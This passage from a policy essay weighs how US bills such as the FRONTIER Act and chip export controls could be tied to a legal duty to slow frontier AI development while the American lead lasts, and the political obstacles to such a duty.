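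None of the main proposals works this way, but separate bills contain parts of such a law. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte hoped to bring to a vote in December, would make developers of the largest models publish plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators have discussed a duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The China AI Power Report Act would require an annual official comparison of Chinese and American AI for three years (Siasat, *US senators target China tech loopholes*). A duty based on the US lead would need a similar comparison more than once a year, because the gap changes quickly.

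The biggest obstacle to adding a duty to wait is that supporters of controls don't need the votes of people who want a slowdown. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to stop Chinese companies renting restricted chips abroad, though the Senate had not passed the bill by May. Adding the duty would lose the votes of members who want to win the race, and perhaps the support of AI companies that like controls because they hurt only competitors. Once the duty was in force, those companies would also have a reason to argue that China was closer than it looked, to avoid having to wait.

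A later Congress could also repeal the duty before it ever applied, because companies would lobby against it from the first day, while the longer lead might take years to build. A clause that ended the controls if the duty ended would give China hawks a reason to defend the duty. But if the duty were repealed anyway, the country would lose the other benefits of the controls. A president could also undermine the bargain by issuing export licences, even with the duty still in place. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the H200 rule alone could allow up to a million chips into China.

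A weak federal duty could even reduce caution. Both the Senate draft and Obernolte's package would override some state AI laws. If Congress replaced those laws with a federal duty with many exceptions, companies might have fewer obligations than before.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agreement under which countries that make advanced chips would sell them only to countries that regulate frontier AI. The selling countries would first have to regulate their own companies, which the United States has not done. Marsh favours a smaller step, allowing exports of chips that carry hardware for checking where they are or how their owners use them. This would give China more compute and shorten the American lead, but inspectors would later have a better chance of verifying a pause.
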